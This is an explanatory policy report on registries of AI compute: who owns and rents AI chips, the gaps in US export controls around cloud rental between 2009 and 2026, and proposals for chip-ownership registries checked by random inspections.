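# Registries of AI compute and the limits of government visibility through cloud providers

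## What a compute registry could record, and who stands between a chip and its user

A compute registry is an official record of the computing power, or "compute", that trains and runs AI models. Companies are legally required to report the information that keeps it current. The registry could list the processors, the buildings that house them, the customers who rent them or the jobs those customers run. The choice matters because the firm that bought a chip is often not the firm whose model is running on it. Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a database of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI. They rent from cloud companies, some of which rent chips from other companies.

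Governments want this information partly to enforce export controls. The United States restricts sales of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025), and its officials want to know where the chips end up and who uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites an estimate, with significant uncertainty, that over 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024.

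Governments also regulate large training runs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents. An authority that would otherwise rely on developers to come forward has reason to want a second source of information about training runs.

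A registry could also record electricity demand. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports an estimate that the world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice the consumption of New York City. Grid planners would like to know in advance where such demand will arise.

### Chips, clusters and three measures of compute

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations in AI models, which consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that make up most of the world's AI compute. Its H100, which draws up to 700 watts, is a common standard of comparison for other chips. Manufacturers commonly build four or eight H100s into a server. Operators mount the servers in racks and network the racks into a cluster, a set of chips that can work on one job. A data centre is the building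 that houses the cluster and its power supply and cooling, and it may hold the clusters of several owners.

Clusters vary widely in size. Erben and colleagues report that Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s, while the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a variant that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. In July 2024, the Memphis cluster of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, became the first to reach 100,000 H100s.

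The simplest way to measure this hardware is to count chips. An inspector can check the count against invoices or by walking through the data center, but the count gives an obsolete chip the same weight as a new one.

Speed, in operations per second (FLOP/s), corrects for that, but a chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Both figures assume "sparsity", a shortcut for models in which half the parameters are zero. Without it the values are half, according to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a university's page on its own machines, so the 16-bit figure is 989 trillion, close to 10^15. If a reporting form specified only "performance", respondents could honestly give figures for the same chip that differ fourfold. United States export law removes part of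 the ambiguity with total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the peak rate in trillions by the bit length. The H100's TPP without sparsity is about 15,800 at either length, and the American rule of 2026 on remote use sets its threshold for rented compute in the same unit.

Epoch AI converts everything into H100-equivalents instead, by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, by that of the H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as about 2.3 million H100s. The unit is handy, but it leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal when a model is answering users. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the peak 8-bit speed of all AI chips sold grew by a factor of 2.6, while an Epoch AI index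 of how many requests from AI agents the same chips could serve at once grew by a factor of 4.6. The index has weaknesses too (in a check with one model, Nvidia's GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput), but a registry with a single unit fixed in law would clearly miss some changes in what chips can do.

Total FLOP, without the "per second", counts the operations done over a whole job. Speed describes what a machine can do, and total FLOP what somebody did with it. Erben and colleagues give the formula

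C = N × H × L × U

where C is the training compute, N the number of chips, H the peak speed of each, L the length of the run in seconds and U the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. In the training of language models U typically lies between 20 and 60 per cent. One H100 that runs for 90 days at 40 per cent does 10^15 × 7.8 million × 0.4 operations, or about 3 × 10^21. Alone it would need nearly 800 years to reach the European threshold of 10^25. Some 3,200 H100s would get there in the 90 days; at the ends of the utilisation range the answer is 2,100 or 6,400. At 700 watts each, 3,200 chips draw 2.2 megawatts, and the whole facility perhaps twice that, which is a modest load for a data centre.

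The number and speed of a cluster's chips determine the most work it can have done in a given time, but not how much it did. The chips may have sat idle for a month, answered users' requests, or run small jobs for fifty customers.

### Four things a government could register

| Object | Who holds the information | How often it changes | Question for which it is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and their owners | Chip makers, server sellers, owners | With each sale, move or retirement | Who has how much capacity? |
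| Data centres | Building owners, operators, grid companies | Over months and years, as new halls open | Where is the capacity, and how much power does it need? |
| Customers | Cloud providers and resellers | With each contract, which may last years or hours | Who has the use of the capacity? |
| Workloads | The customer; the provider in part | From hour to hour, though a large training run usually lasts two to four months | What is the capacity doing? |

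A register of chips would work much like a register of cars, recording each chip's serial number, owner and perhaps address, and requiring each sale to be reported. Ownership would be hard to define, however. Outside investors or a data-centre developer may hold hardware jointly with the AI company that uses it, often through a special-purpose company, and a firm that owns its cluster outright may have pledged it as security for a loan. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally and advises against using its figures to judge a company's assets, but a statute would have to specify whether ownership means legal title, control or possession.

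Data centres are easier to register because they stay where they are and need building permits and grid connections. A registry would naturally record each one's electrical capacity, but this converts only roughly into compute. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Converting that into chips requires assuming a mix of chip generations, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A building's electrical capacity also does not reveal who its tenants are.

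Cloud providers already hold much of what a register of customers would contain, because they need it for billing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compare them to banks, which must identify their clients under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. They also distinguish between keeping a record and reporting it. A provider might keep its customer files and hand them over only on a legal demand, or the law might require it to notify the state whenever a customer starts a large training run. Only a standing duty to notify would turn these files into a registry. A company that runs its own chips has, strictly speaking, no customer, so Heim and colleagues would treat internal use like any other use.

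A regulator of AI models most wants to know about workloads, but hardly any outsider has full information about them. The developer knows the model, the data and the purpose. The provider can probably distinguish training a model from serving it to users and measure the compute each uses, but it cannot check finer details without access to the customer's code and data.

The same division applies to the methods for estimating total FLOP. The formula above needs facts about hardware, which a provider could help to confirm. An alternative multiplies the model's active parameters by the number of training tokens (pieces of text), then by six, because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes about four more. For Llama 3.1 405B this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differ by a factor of two at most. They prefer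 the hardware method for regulation because many developers keep the sizes of their models and training data secret. They would also let developers report averages instead of a log for every chip, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips a component fails about every 30 minutes.

Entries in any of these records begin as declarations. Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking that declared work is what its owner claims and showing that there is no undeclared work. Undeclared work might run in a known data centre whose capacity the declarations do not fully account for. A registry helps in that case because it gives the total capacity that the declarations should add up to. Undeclared work might also run in a data centre that nobody has declared, and inspectors would then need other means, such as whistleblowers or intelligence services.

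### From the chip maker to the end user

In a hypothetical case, Alder, an American firm, designs a chip. Birch, a company in Singapore, buys 4,000 of them and rents out their computing power. The chips are in a Malaysian data center owned by a third firm, Cedar. Dogwood, a reseller in Dubai, rents the whole cluster from Birch and rents out portions of it. One of its customers is Elm, a developer in Brazil, which is training a model for an insurance company.

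Alder knows how many chips it shipped and whom it billed, but it may well have billed a server manufacturer rather than Birch. *Segment Information*, a note in Nvidia's annual report, lists distributors, server manufacturers and system integrators as direct customers, along with cloud companies and AI developers. For fiscal year 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan related to end customers in the United States and Europe. Its use of an estimate suggests that it cannot identify all end customers from its sales records alone.

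Nvidia's published accounts are also a poor guide to where its chips are. In the same year, the company switched from reporting revenue by shipping destination to reporting it by the location of the direct customer's headquarters, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). One direct customer accounted for 22 per cent of all revenue.

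The server manufacturer usually knows the buyer and at least the first delivery address. After that, Birch, the chip owner, knows the most about the hardware, including which machines it has, when they arrived and when they began to earn money. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that CoreWeave, an American cloud company, put the gap between arrival and revenue at about three months in May 2025 and said it had fallen to weeks by the end of that year. A registry based on sales would therefore count chips as capacity before they were in use.

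As a colocation operator, Cedar supplies space, power and cooling for servers that others own. It knows who its tenant is, how much power the tenant has contracted for and uses, and which technicians enter the building. It ordinarily has no login to the servers, may not know which chips they contain, and has no business reason to ask who rents the servers from Birch.

Birch is both the owner and the cloud provider. It sells infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent processing, storage and networks and run their own choice of software on them. Birch can see the account, the payments, the machines in use and the volume of traffic, but the account is in Dogwood's name. Unless the contract obliges Dogwood to give Birch its clients' names, Birch sees one customer with 4,000 chips and may be unable to tell whether that customer has two clients or two hundred. Large firms also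 resell compute. Epoch AI observes that Microsoft gets some of its compute from smaller specialised clouds and rents it to its own customers.

Dogwood knows Elm as a paying account, with a contact address and a number of chip-hours. It sees more of the machines if it runs its own management software on them than if it only passes on access. Elm knows what it is training and for whom. The insurance company is the end user, for whom the computing is done, and it may not know which country the chips are in.

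If Elm had kept the model and sold answers from it over the internet, the chain would have extended to everyone who typed in a question. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, so the provider's duties apply only when the customer decides what the chips do.

Suppose officials now try to find Elm. A Malaysian official with a register of data centres would find Cedar and could learn about Birch from Cedar. An American official with a register of chips would find Alder's sale to the server manufacturer. If the manufacturer also had to report, the official would find Birch and an address in Malaysia too. To get further, either official would need Birch's customer records, which lead to Dubai.

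### Who owns the world's AI chips, and who uses them

Public figures on chip ownership are inferred, because companies seldom disclose their purchases. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI first uses average prices to convert chip makers' reported revenue into numbers of chips. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers make up about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. It puts whatever it cannot attribute to an owner under "Other".

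On these estimates, makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the total, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. The industry calls companies of this size hyperscalers. Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. A registry that covered these five companies would include most of the hardware, but it would miss the small owners and resellers that a customer trying to avoid detection would presumably use.

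Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, or a little more than 1 million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled chips and any compute they rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports an estimate by Aqib Zakaria of about 2.7 million that includes both, though it may not refer to the same date as the first figure. The article's own calculation, which starts from workloads instead of chips, gives 2.8 million. That calculation relies on a guess that a fifth of China's installed chips are working at any moment, so its agreement with Zakaria's estimate is weaker support than it looks, and the article says both numbers could be wrong.

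All these figures credit rented compute to the landlord. Epoch AI has estimated separately how much the largest developers had in use in December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90 per cent interval | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | The parent company's |
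| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly the parent company's |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, well under half of the 16 million that were probably in use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware, so they were renting roughly 3 million H100-equivalents between them.

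It is hard to say how much more was rented out. Hyperscalers rent out chips, but they also use them for their own AI laboratories and for products such as search and ad ranking, and Epoch AI considers the relative size of these uses quite unclear. *AI Chip Users* (2026) says only that a large portion of Google's compute is unavailable to Google DeepMind because other firms rent it or other parts of the company need it. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, but not all of that is rented out, since the division also runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. Most of Oracle's AI chips serve cloud customers. Meta had no cloud division when Epoch AI compiled its data, and was renting compute from Google and CoreWeave in addition to using its own.

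A single contract can also change this division. At the end of 2025, xAI was the one large specialist developer that owned most of the compute it used, much of it at two sites in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. That contract would not change the entry for Colossus 1 in a register of chips or of data centres.

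## 2009 to 2025: export rules that covered the chip but not its rental

United States export law let officials follow an AI chip to its buyer, but until November 2026 it gave them little control over who rented the chip afterwards. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to commodities, software and technology, where "technology" means technical information such as manuals and plans. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, licenses the movement of these items out of the United States, between foreign countries, or between holders within a foreign country. Someone can rent computing power over the internet without receiving any of these items.

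### The opinions of 2009 and 2014

BIS settled its position on rented computing 13 years before it restricted exports of AI chips. In October 2008 an inquirer asked whether its export regulations covered "grid" and "cloud" computing, in which customers run programs on other people's machines over the internet. The inquirer added that the provider could not see which application a customer was running.

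BIS (2009) answered in January that providing computational capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A provider would become an exporter only if it also sent controlled software, or instructions that were not publicly available, to the customer. BIS reasoned that the provider does not export the results of the computing either, because a customer who takes them abroad gets the main benefit of doing so. A foreign customer could not be the exporter, since the regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States.

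The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. This was the most important part of the letter for anyone hoping to build a registry of customers, because providers had no reason under export law to collect the information the registry would need.

The regulations did contain one restriction on remote use. Exporters could ship certain computers without an individual licence on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria had no access to them, in person or over a network. The inquirer argued that cloud software sends each job to whichever machines are free, so nobody could tell whether a given user was on a restricted one. BIS agreed that the condition did not apply where users might draw on several systems at once and the operator could not tell which machines each user was on.

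Americans still needed a licence for any service they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability that the service would do so, but a provider that could not see its customers' programs would seldom have had even that awareness. Treasury Department sanctions could also require a licence for services to particular countries or people.

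BIS lists a second cloud opinion, from January 2011, on "deemed exports", meaning the release of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. The third, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014), concerned online shops whose customers used an application on the seller's server instead of downloading it. BIS applied its 2009 reasoning. The foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country, although some technology might. Certain foreign governments needed a licence to receive a copy of the encryption software but not to use it on the server. DeButts (2014), a legal commentary, concluded that the three opinions showed how providers could sell computing and storage abroad without export authorisation.

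An advisory opinion has limited force. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations, and it was considering a shared pool of ordinary computers. When a developer rents 4,000 identified AI chips for three months, the operator knows exactly which machines that customer is using. The argument for dropping the access restriction would therefore not apply to such a contract, though the main argument, that the provider ships nothing to the user, still would.

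### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 BIS added advanced computing chips, and computers that contain them, to its control list and required licences to send them to China or Macau. The licence requirement depended on where the chips were going, although BIS was concerned about what people would compute with them. As BIS (2023) restated the case a year later, AI models trained on such chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems.

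The same was true of a companion rule on supercomputers, although BIS classed it as a control on end use. A seller needed a licence for items that it knew would go into a supercomputer in China or Macau. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second) with 64-bit numbers, or 200 with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). It explained that it did not mean computers linked over the internet across long distances. Because the rule applied only to supercomputers in China or Macau, it did not cover a Chinese laboratory that used an equally powerful machine in another country.

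A Chinese company could also build its own data centre abroad and have the chips delivered there. BIS closed that route with a second rule, published in October 2023 and effective from 17 November. The rule extended the licence requirement for AI chips to more countries, which BIS groups together because of national-security, missile or arms-embargo concerns. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were not among them. To export to countries still off the list, a seller now needed a licence if it knew, at the time of export, that the chips were for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

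BIS said openly that it wanted to prevent such companies from setting up servers in other countries to continue training AI models there. The test survived later policy changes. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing framework that it never enforced, and the rule's withdrawal created doubt about what remained of the older controls. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026), BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

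The 2023 rule also gave officials a better record of shipments. Exporters had to mark in their electronic filings which products in broader categories, such as general computers or encryption hardware, reached the performance levels set for AI chips. They also had to print the control classification on the commercial invoice, so that foreign buyers would recognise controlled hardware when it arrived. Neither requirement gave officials information about the customers who would later use the machines.

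### What "for an entity" left open

The new test covered chips going to an otherwise unrestricted country "for an entity" headquartered in one of the listed places. If Birch, the Singaporean company with 4,000 chips in Malaysia, belongs to a Chinese group, the seller clearly needs a licence. The result is less clear if Birch is independent but Elm, the developer at the end of the chain, is from Shanghai instead of Brazil. Birch bought and owns the chips, while Elm uses them, and the rule did not specify whether that makes them "for" Birch or "for" Elm.

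Three things supported Birch. The example BIS gave in the regulation was a Chinese-headquartered cloud or data server provider, which rents out computing power rather than renting it from others. The 2009 opinion was still in place. In the same document, BIS also asked the public what "additional regulations" might be needed for customers who develop large AI models on rented infrastructure, and how a provider could identify them. This would have been an odd question if BIS believed it had just restricted the Chinese customers among them, but it isn't proof, because BIS was asking about customers in general.

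A reply about repairs in the same document supports the same conclusion. BIS held that a machine gets a new end user when it goes to a repair shop, but not when a technician visits and the owner keeps possession and control. Birch likewise keeps possession while Elm is logged in. The comparison is imperfect because a technician, unlike Elm, does not use the machine for his own work.

There was also a case for reading the rule to cover Elm. In ordinary English, a data centre that Birch builds to serve one Chinese tenant is "for" that tenant. BIS said the purpose was to stop Chinese companies from training models on servers abroad, which they can do as well on rented servers as on their own. A note to a related rule on foreign-made chips also listed the "end-user" separately from the purchaser and the consignee among the parties whose headquarters mattered. Even on this reading, the control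 would have had a large gap, because the seller had to know about Elm at the time of export. If Elm signed its contract a year after delivery, the original sale remained lawful.

Most outside readers took the narrower view. Heim and Egan (2023) told BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that its controls did not prohibit Chinese entities from using restricted chips through a cloud provider. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that, before November 2026, the controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where exporting the chips would have required a licence. National Law Review (2026) says more cautiously that it "appeared" Chinese companies could rent the chips, at least as BIS enforced the law, though BIS has since taken the position that the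 2023 wording always covered rental.

The narrow view affected the Entity List, the American blacklist of foreign organisations. BIS explained that the list's licence requirements apply when a listed organisation is a party to an export, re-export or transfer. If renting out computing power is none of these, a listed company could rent the chips that it could not buy. Heim and Egan recommended that BIS stop American providers from supplying very large amounts of compute to listed organisations.

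### A delivered chip and a metered one

Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Egan, then at Harvard, answered BIS's question about rented infrastructure. They argued that a government can control rented compute more precisely than chips it has allowed to leave the country.

| Control over | Delivered chips | Rented compute |
|---|---|---|
| Country | First destination only | Provider can refuse access by location or jurisdiction |
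| User | First buyer only | Possible, if the provider keeps checking identities |
| Use | None | Partial: the amount of compute suggests the scale of the project |
| Later changes | None | Provider can restrict or end access at any time |

They argue that a small number of advanced chips gives a Chinese organisation little it could not get at home, but that chips from many small deliveries can be pooled into a large cluster, and the seller cannot recall them. A cloud tenant, by contrast, has computing power only while the provider supplies it, and the provider's billing records are enough to tell large users from small ones.

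Heim and Egan therefore opposed a general ban on Chinese customers. They wanted identity checks for the largest users and refusals for named organisations of concern. They argued that a ban would take business from American providers, encourage China to develop its own capacity and send customers to countries with fewer rules. They also thought that the United States could safely wait, because American developers would probably reach the next generation of models first and discover the dangers. The government could then have Chinese customers' access shut off quickly.

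The opposing view is that rental defeats the purpose of controlling the chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, call cloud access "a path of least resistance" for organisations that cannot import the hardware. They report that the House of Representatives' committee on China considered the use of American chips housed outside China a loophole. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export-control authority to cloud services. An H100 does the same calculations for a tenant as for an owner, so if the aim is to limit the models that Chinese developers can train, a rule that covers only ownership is not enough.

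Heim and Egan's case depends on someone checking the usage records and being willing to act on them. Their table describes what providers could do under a system of checks that did not exist in 2023, when export law did not even require providers to ask where a customer was from. Such a system also works best when the provider is American. If Birch is Singaporean and its reseller is in Dubai, those two firms hold the usage records and can cut off the customer, while the US government has to persuade them or threaten their supply of chips. Heim and Egan foresaw part of this problem, warning that American providers might respond to unilateral rules by moving overseas data centres into foreign ownership.

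Ending a rental also has less effect than the comparison with a delivered chip suggests, because a developer that has finished a training run can download the model and keep it. And a customer can divide its work among providers so that each one records only modest use. Members of a working group convened by Tang and Tran's institute estimated that if a job could be split across about ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower than the size of job officials wanted to catch. That would bring many more ordinary customers under scrutiny.

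A ban also has drawbacks. Tang and Tran expect that tighter cloud rules could push Chinese firms towards buying hardware, including through grey markets and smuggling, and no one can meter the use of a smuggled chip. Both positions are consistent with the view that rental with identity checks may well be easier to control than a shipped chip. But between 2023 and 2026, export law let Chinese customers rent without such checks, so they got the computing power without the American government gaining any of the advantages in the table.

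### Signs of Chinese rental in Southeast Asia

Trade patterns are the most familiar evidence that Chinese companies used this opening. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the rankings of advanced AI chip importers as the United States tightened its controls in the early 2020s, and observers regularly placed them in the top ten. It attributes this to demand moving from China to neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to supply computing power to Chinese customers. Heim and Egan noted with surprise in December 2023 that Singapore had accounted for 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in a recent quarter.

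These figures cover sales and shipments, and the presence of Chinese tenants is inferred from them. American cloud companies and local businesses also use data centres in the region, and some chips may have been headed elsewhere.

The legal position depended on which explanation was true. Until November 2026, a sale to an independent operator in any of the four countries did not require a destination-based licence. Renting the chips to a Chinese customer was lawful as the rules were then read, but sending them on to China without a licence was illegal. According to National Law Review, some diversion probably took place, though there was little obvious reason for it when rental seemed to be legal. The estimate that over 100,000 restricted chips reached China in 2024 suggests that many buyers still chose diversion. Tang and Tran point out that owning hardware can be cheaper than renting it,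 and an owner is also less exposed to a change of policy.

Tang and Tran cite news investigations reporting that people or organisations linked to China obtained cloud services by hiding their identities behind intermediaries in countries with permissive rules. Unlike import statistics, these reports are evidence of access itself, but Tang and Tran's summary does not establish how much computing was involved or whether it was used to train large models. The concealment also does not prove that the rental broke export law. A customer might hide its nationality because the provider's own policy excluded it, because it feared a future rule, or because it was under sanctions. The service itself would probably have been illegal only in the last case.

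Estimates of China's total compute give some idea of the possible scale of foreign rentals. Aqib Zakaria's estimate, which adds smuggled chips and foreign rentals, is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents higher than Epoch AI's count of Chinese-owned chips. Smuggled chips account for an unknown part of that gap, and the two estimates may differ in date and method, so the gap does not measure the amount rented.

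BIS evidently believed that the practice was real. When it announced its November 2026 rule, it described remote computing arrangements in third countries as a way around its restrictions, National Law Review reports. According to Legal 500, the rule gave data centres already supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence, which suggests that BIS expected to find some.

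## From 2023: proposals for a registry of chips and their owners

BIS could learn from export filings which AI chips had left the United States, but not who owned them a year later. In 2023 researchers published two designs for an up-to-date record of ownership, one to support rules on training large models and the other to catch smugglers. Both combined a list of chips with random inspections, because the accuracy of an unchecked list would depend on what owners chose to declare.

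### From the factory to the final owner

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described how governments could enforce limits on large training runs, either at home or under a treaty. Inspectors would take a random sample of a company's chips and look for traces of forbidden training. They can draw a fair sample only from a complete list, so the plan needs a directory of AI chips and their owners.

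Shavit suggests starting the directory at the factories that can make chips at the 14-nanometre level or finer, which efficient AI training requires. There were fewer than two dozen of these worldwide in 2023. An international consortium of governments would count their output, for example through continuous video of key machines. It would learn of new plants by tracking the supply of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

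Chips leave the plant on wafers, discs of silicon that other facilities cut up and package. These facilities are less concentrated, so governments would need a secure record of each transfer. If wafers or chips disappeared, the most recent holder would be responsible. Once a finished chip reached its final owner, the consortium would enter the chip's unique identity number in the directory under that owner's name. The owner would have to report any resale or damage. If an owner reported many chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition, the consortium would investigate whether the owner was hiding them.

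For an inspection, officials could visit the data centre, or the owner could send the chip to a neutral site. A matching serial number confirms that the owner still has the chip and has not secretly resold it. Inspectors would also check for tampering and read a log in which the chip's built-in software records, at random moments, a fingerprint of the model in its memory. This log provides the evidence about training, while the directory only ensures that no chip is left out of the sampling.

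Shavit also estimates the inspections needed in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The sample is large because a month-long run of this size would need only about 1,300 of the 10 million chips, whereas larger runs occupy more chips and are easier to find.

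### A registry for export enforcement

*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) applied the idea to export controls. In this working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald pointed out that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be. They proposed that BIS collect this information as a condition of licences it would normally grant, much as it already required post-shipment reports for certain high-performance computers. Owners would have to report any chip they resold, destroyed or lost.

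Every two weeks BIS would pick serial numbers at random and tell the owners to mail those chips at short notice to an office of the U.S. Commercial Service, which has about 30 suitable locations worldwide. The short notice matters most, because a smuggler would have to get the chip back out of China in time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests a deadline of 24 to 48 hours and an established courier, to make it harder to send the chip from somewhere else. Staff would check the serial number, the packaging receipts and any signs of tampering, then return the chip within a day or two. If a chip didn't arrive, BIS could investigate its current and previous owners, visit the premises or temporarily bar the owner from receiving exports.

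Data centres already replace failed chips, so pulling one out of a working server for inspection may not be very disruptive. Fist and Grunewald estimated that operators replace about 100 of every 2,000 chips a year because of failures, whereas inspectors would request one. Avellar and Grunewald cite a later study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year, or nine in 2,000. At that rate, inspections would increase the number of swaps by about a ninth instead of a hundredth, which still seems tolerable, especially if BIS lends the owner a replacement.

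BIS has since introduced part of this system. It requires inventory logs and half-yearly reports from "Data Center Validated End Users", foreign operators it has approved in advance. For other buyers, its records show how many chips exporters have shipped over time, but not how many are on site today. Avellar and Grunewald therefore still recommended a central registry in 2026. The Chip Security Act, a bill that a House committee approved that March, deals mainly with location checks, although BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that it would also let the Commerce Secretary verify who owns exported chips.

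### How many chips to check

Suppose that a share f of the registered chips is missing. A randomly chosen chip is present with probability 1 − f, and n randomly chosen chips are all present with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of the chips are gone and BIS wants a 90 per cent chance of noticing, n is ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or 229.1, which means 230 checks. The size of the stock does not appear in the formula. It matters only indirectly, because the same number of stolen chips is a smaller share of a larger stock. For a stock of 1 million chips, the numbers are:

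| Chips missing | Share missing | Checks for a 90 per cent chance | Checks for a 99 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 per cent | 230 | 459 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 per cent | 2,302 | 4,603 |
| 100 | 0.01 per cent | 23,025 | 46,050 |

Fist and Grunewald wanted a 90 per cent chance, in every six-month period, of detecting the diversion of 10,000 chips, roughly one large training cluster. That takes about 460 checks a year with 1 million exported chips, their estimate of the stock in 2023. With 10 million chips it takes about 4,600, which they round to 5,000.

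The method deliberately allows some small-scale smuggling. A smuggler with 100 chips will almost certainly escape detection, but 100 chips are too few to build a leading cluster. ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* gives the same figure of 5,000 inspections a year and adds that the checks might deter large-scale smuggling.

The formula works only if inspectors recognise a missing chip when one is in their sample. American prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men connected with the server manufacturer Super Micro had found a way to hide missing chips. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment describes dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, which stood in for machines already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. If such substitutes fool inspectors half the time,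 the share of chips they can detect as missing falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and they need 460 checks instead of 230. Avellar and Grunewald suggest switching on a chip and verifying its identity with a cryptographic key, which is slower than reading a sticker but much harder to fake.

Careless bookkeeping can cause false alarms. If owners have forgotten to report that they scrapped 1 per cent of their chips, 230 checks will probably turn up a missing one even though nobody has smuggled anything. BIS would have to follow up every failed check and penalise late reports, or its inspectors would spend their time looking for scrapped chips. If the checks find no missing chips, it means that a loss of 1 per cent would probably have been detected, not that there is a 90 per cent probability that no chips were smuggled.

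### Chips that were never registered

Inspectors can sample only registered chips. A company that properly accounts for 5,000 registered chips in Singapore but keeps 5,000 unregistered chips elsewhere will pass every random check, even if inspectors increase the sample to 50,000.

To find the unregistered chips, officials need to know how many chips exist. They can then draw up a balance:

chips made = registered + scrapped + in transit or storage + unaccounted for

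Suppose manufacturers have made 1 million chips. The registry lists 930,000 as installed, owners have proved they scrapped 20,000, and shipping and warehouse records cover 40,000. That leaves 10,000 unaccounted for, and the custody records show who had them last. Officials also need random checks, because a registered chip that its owner has secretly sold still counts as registered and leaves no gap in the totals.

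An owner could hide chips by reporting them as scrapped, which is hard to check and also removes them from the list from which inspectors draw their sample. Shavit would investigate large losses, but an owner of 100,000 chips could report 450 to 5,000 failures a year without exceeding the failure rate, depending on which of the two rates mentioned above is used. Inspectors would have to see the broken chips, or at least a sample of them.

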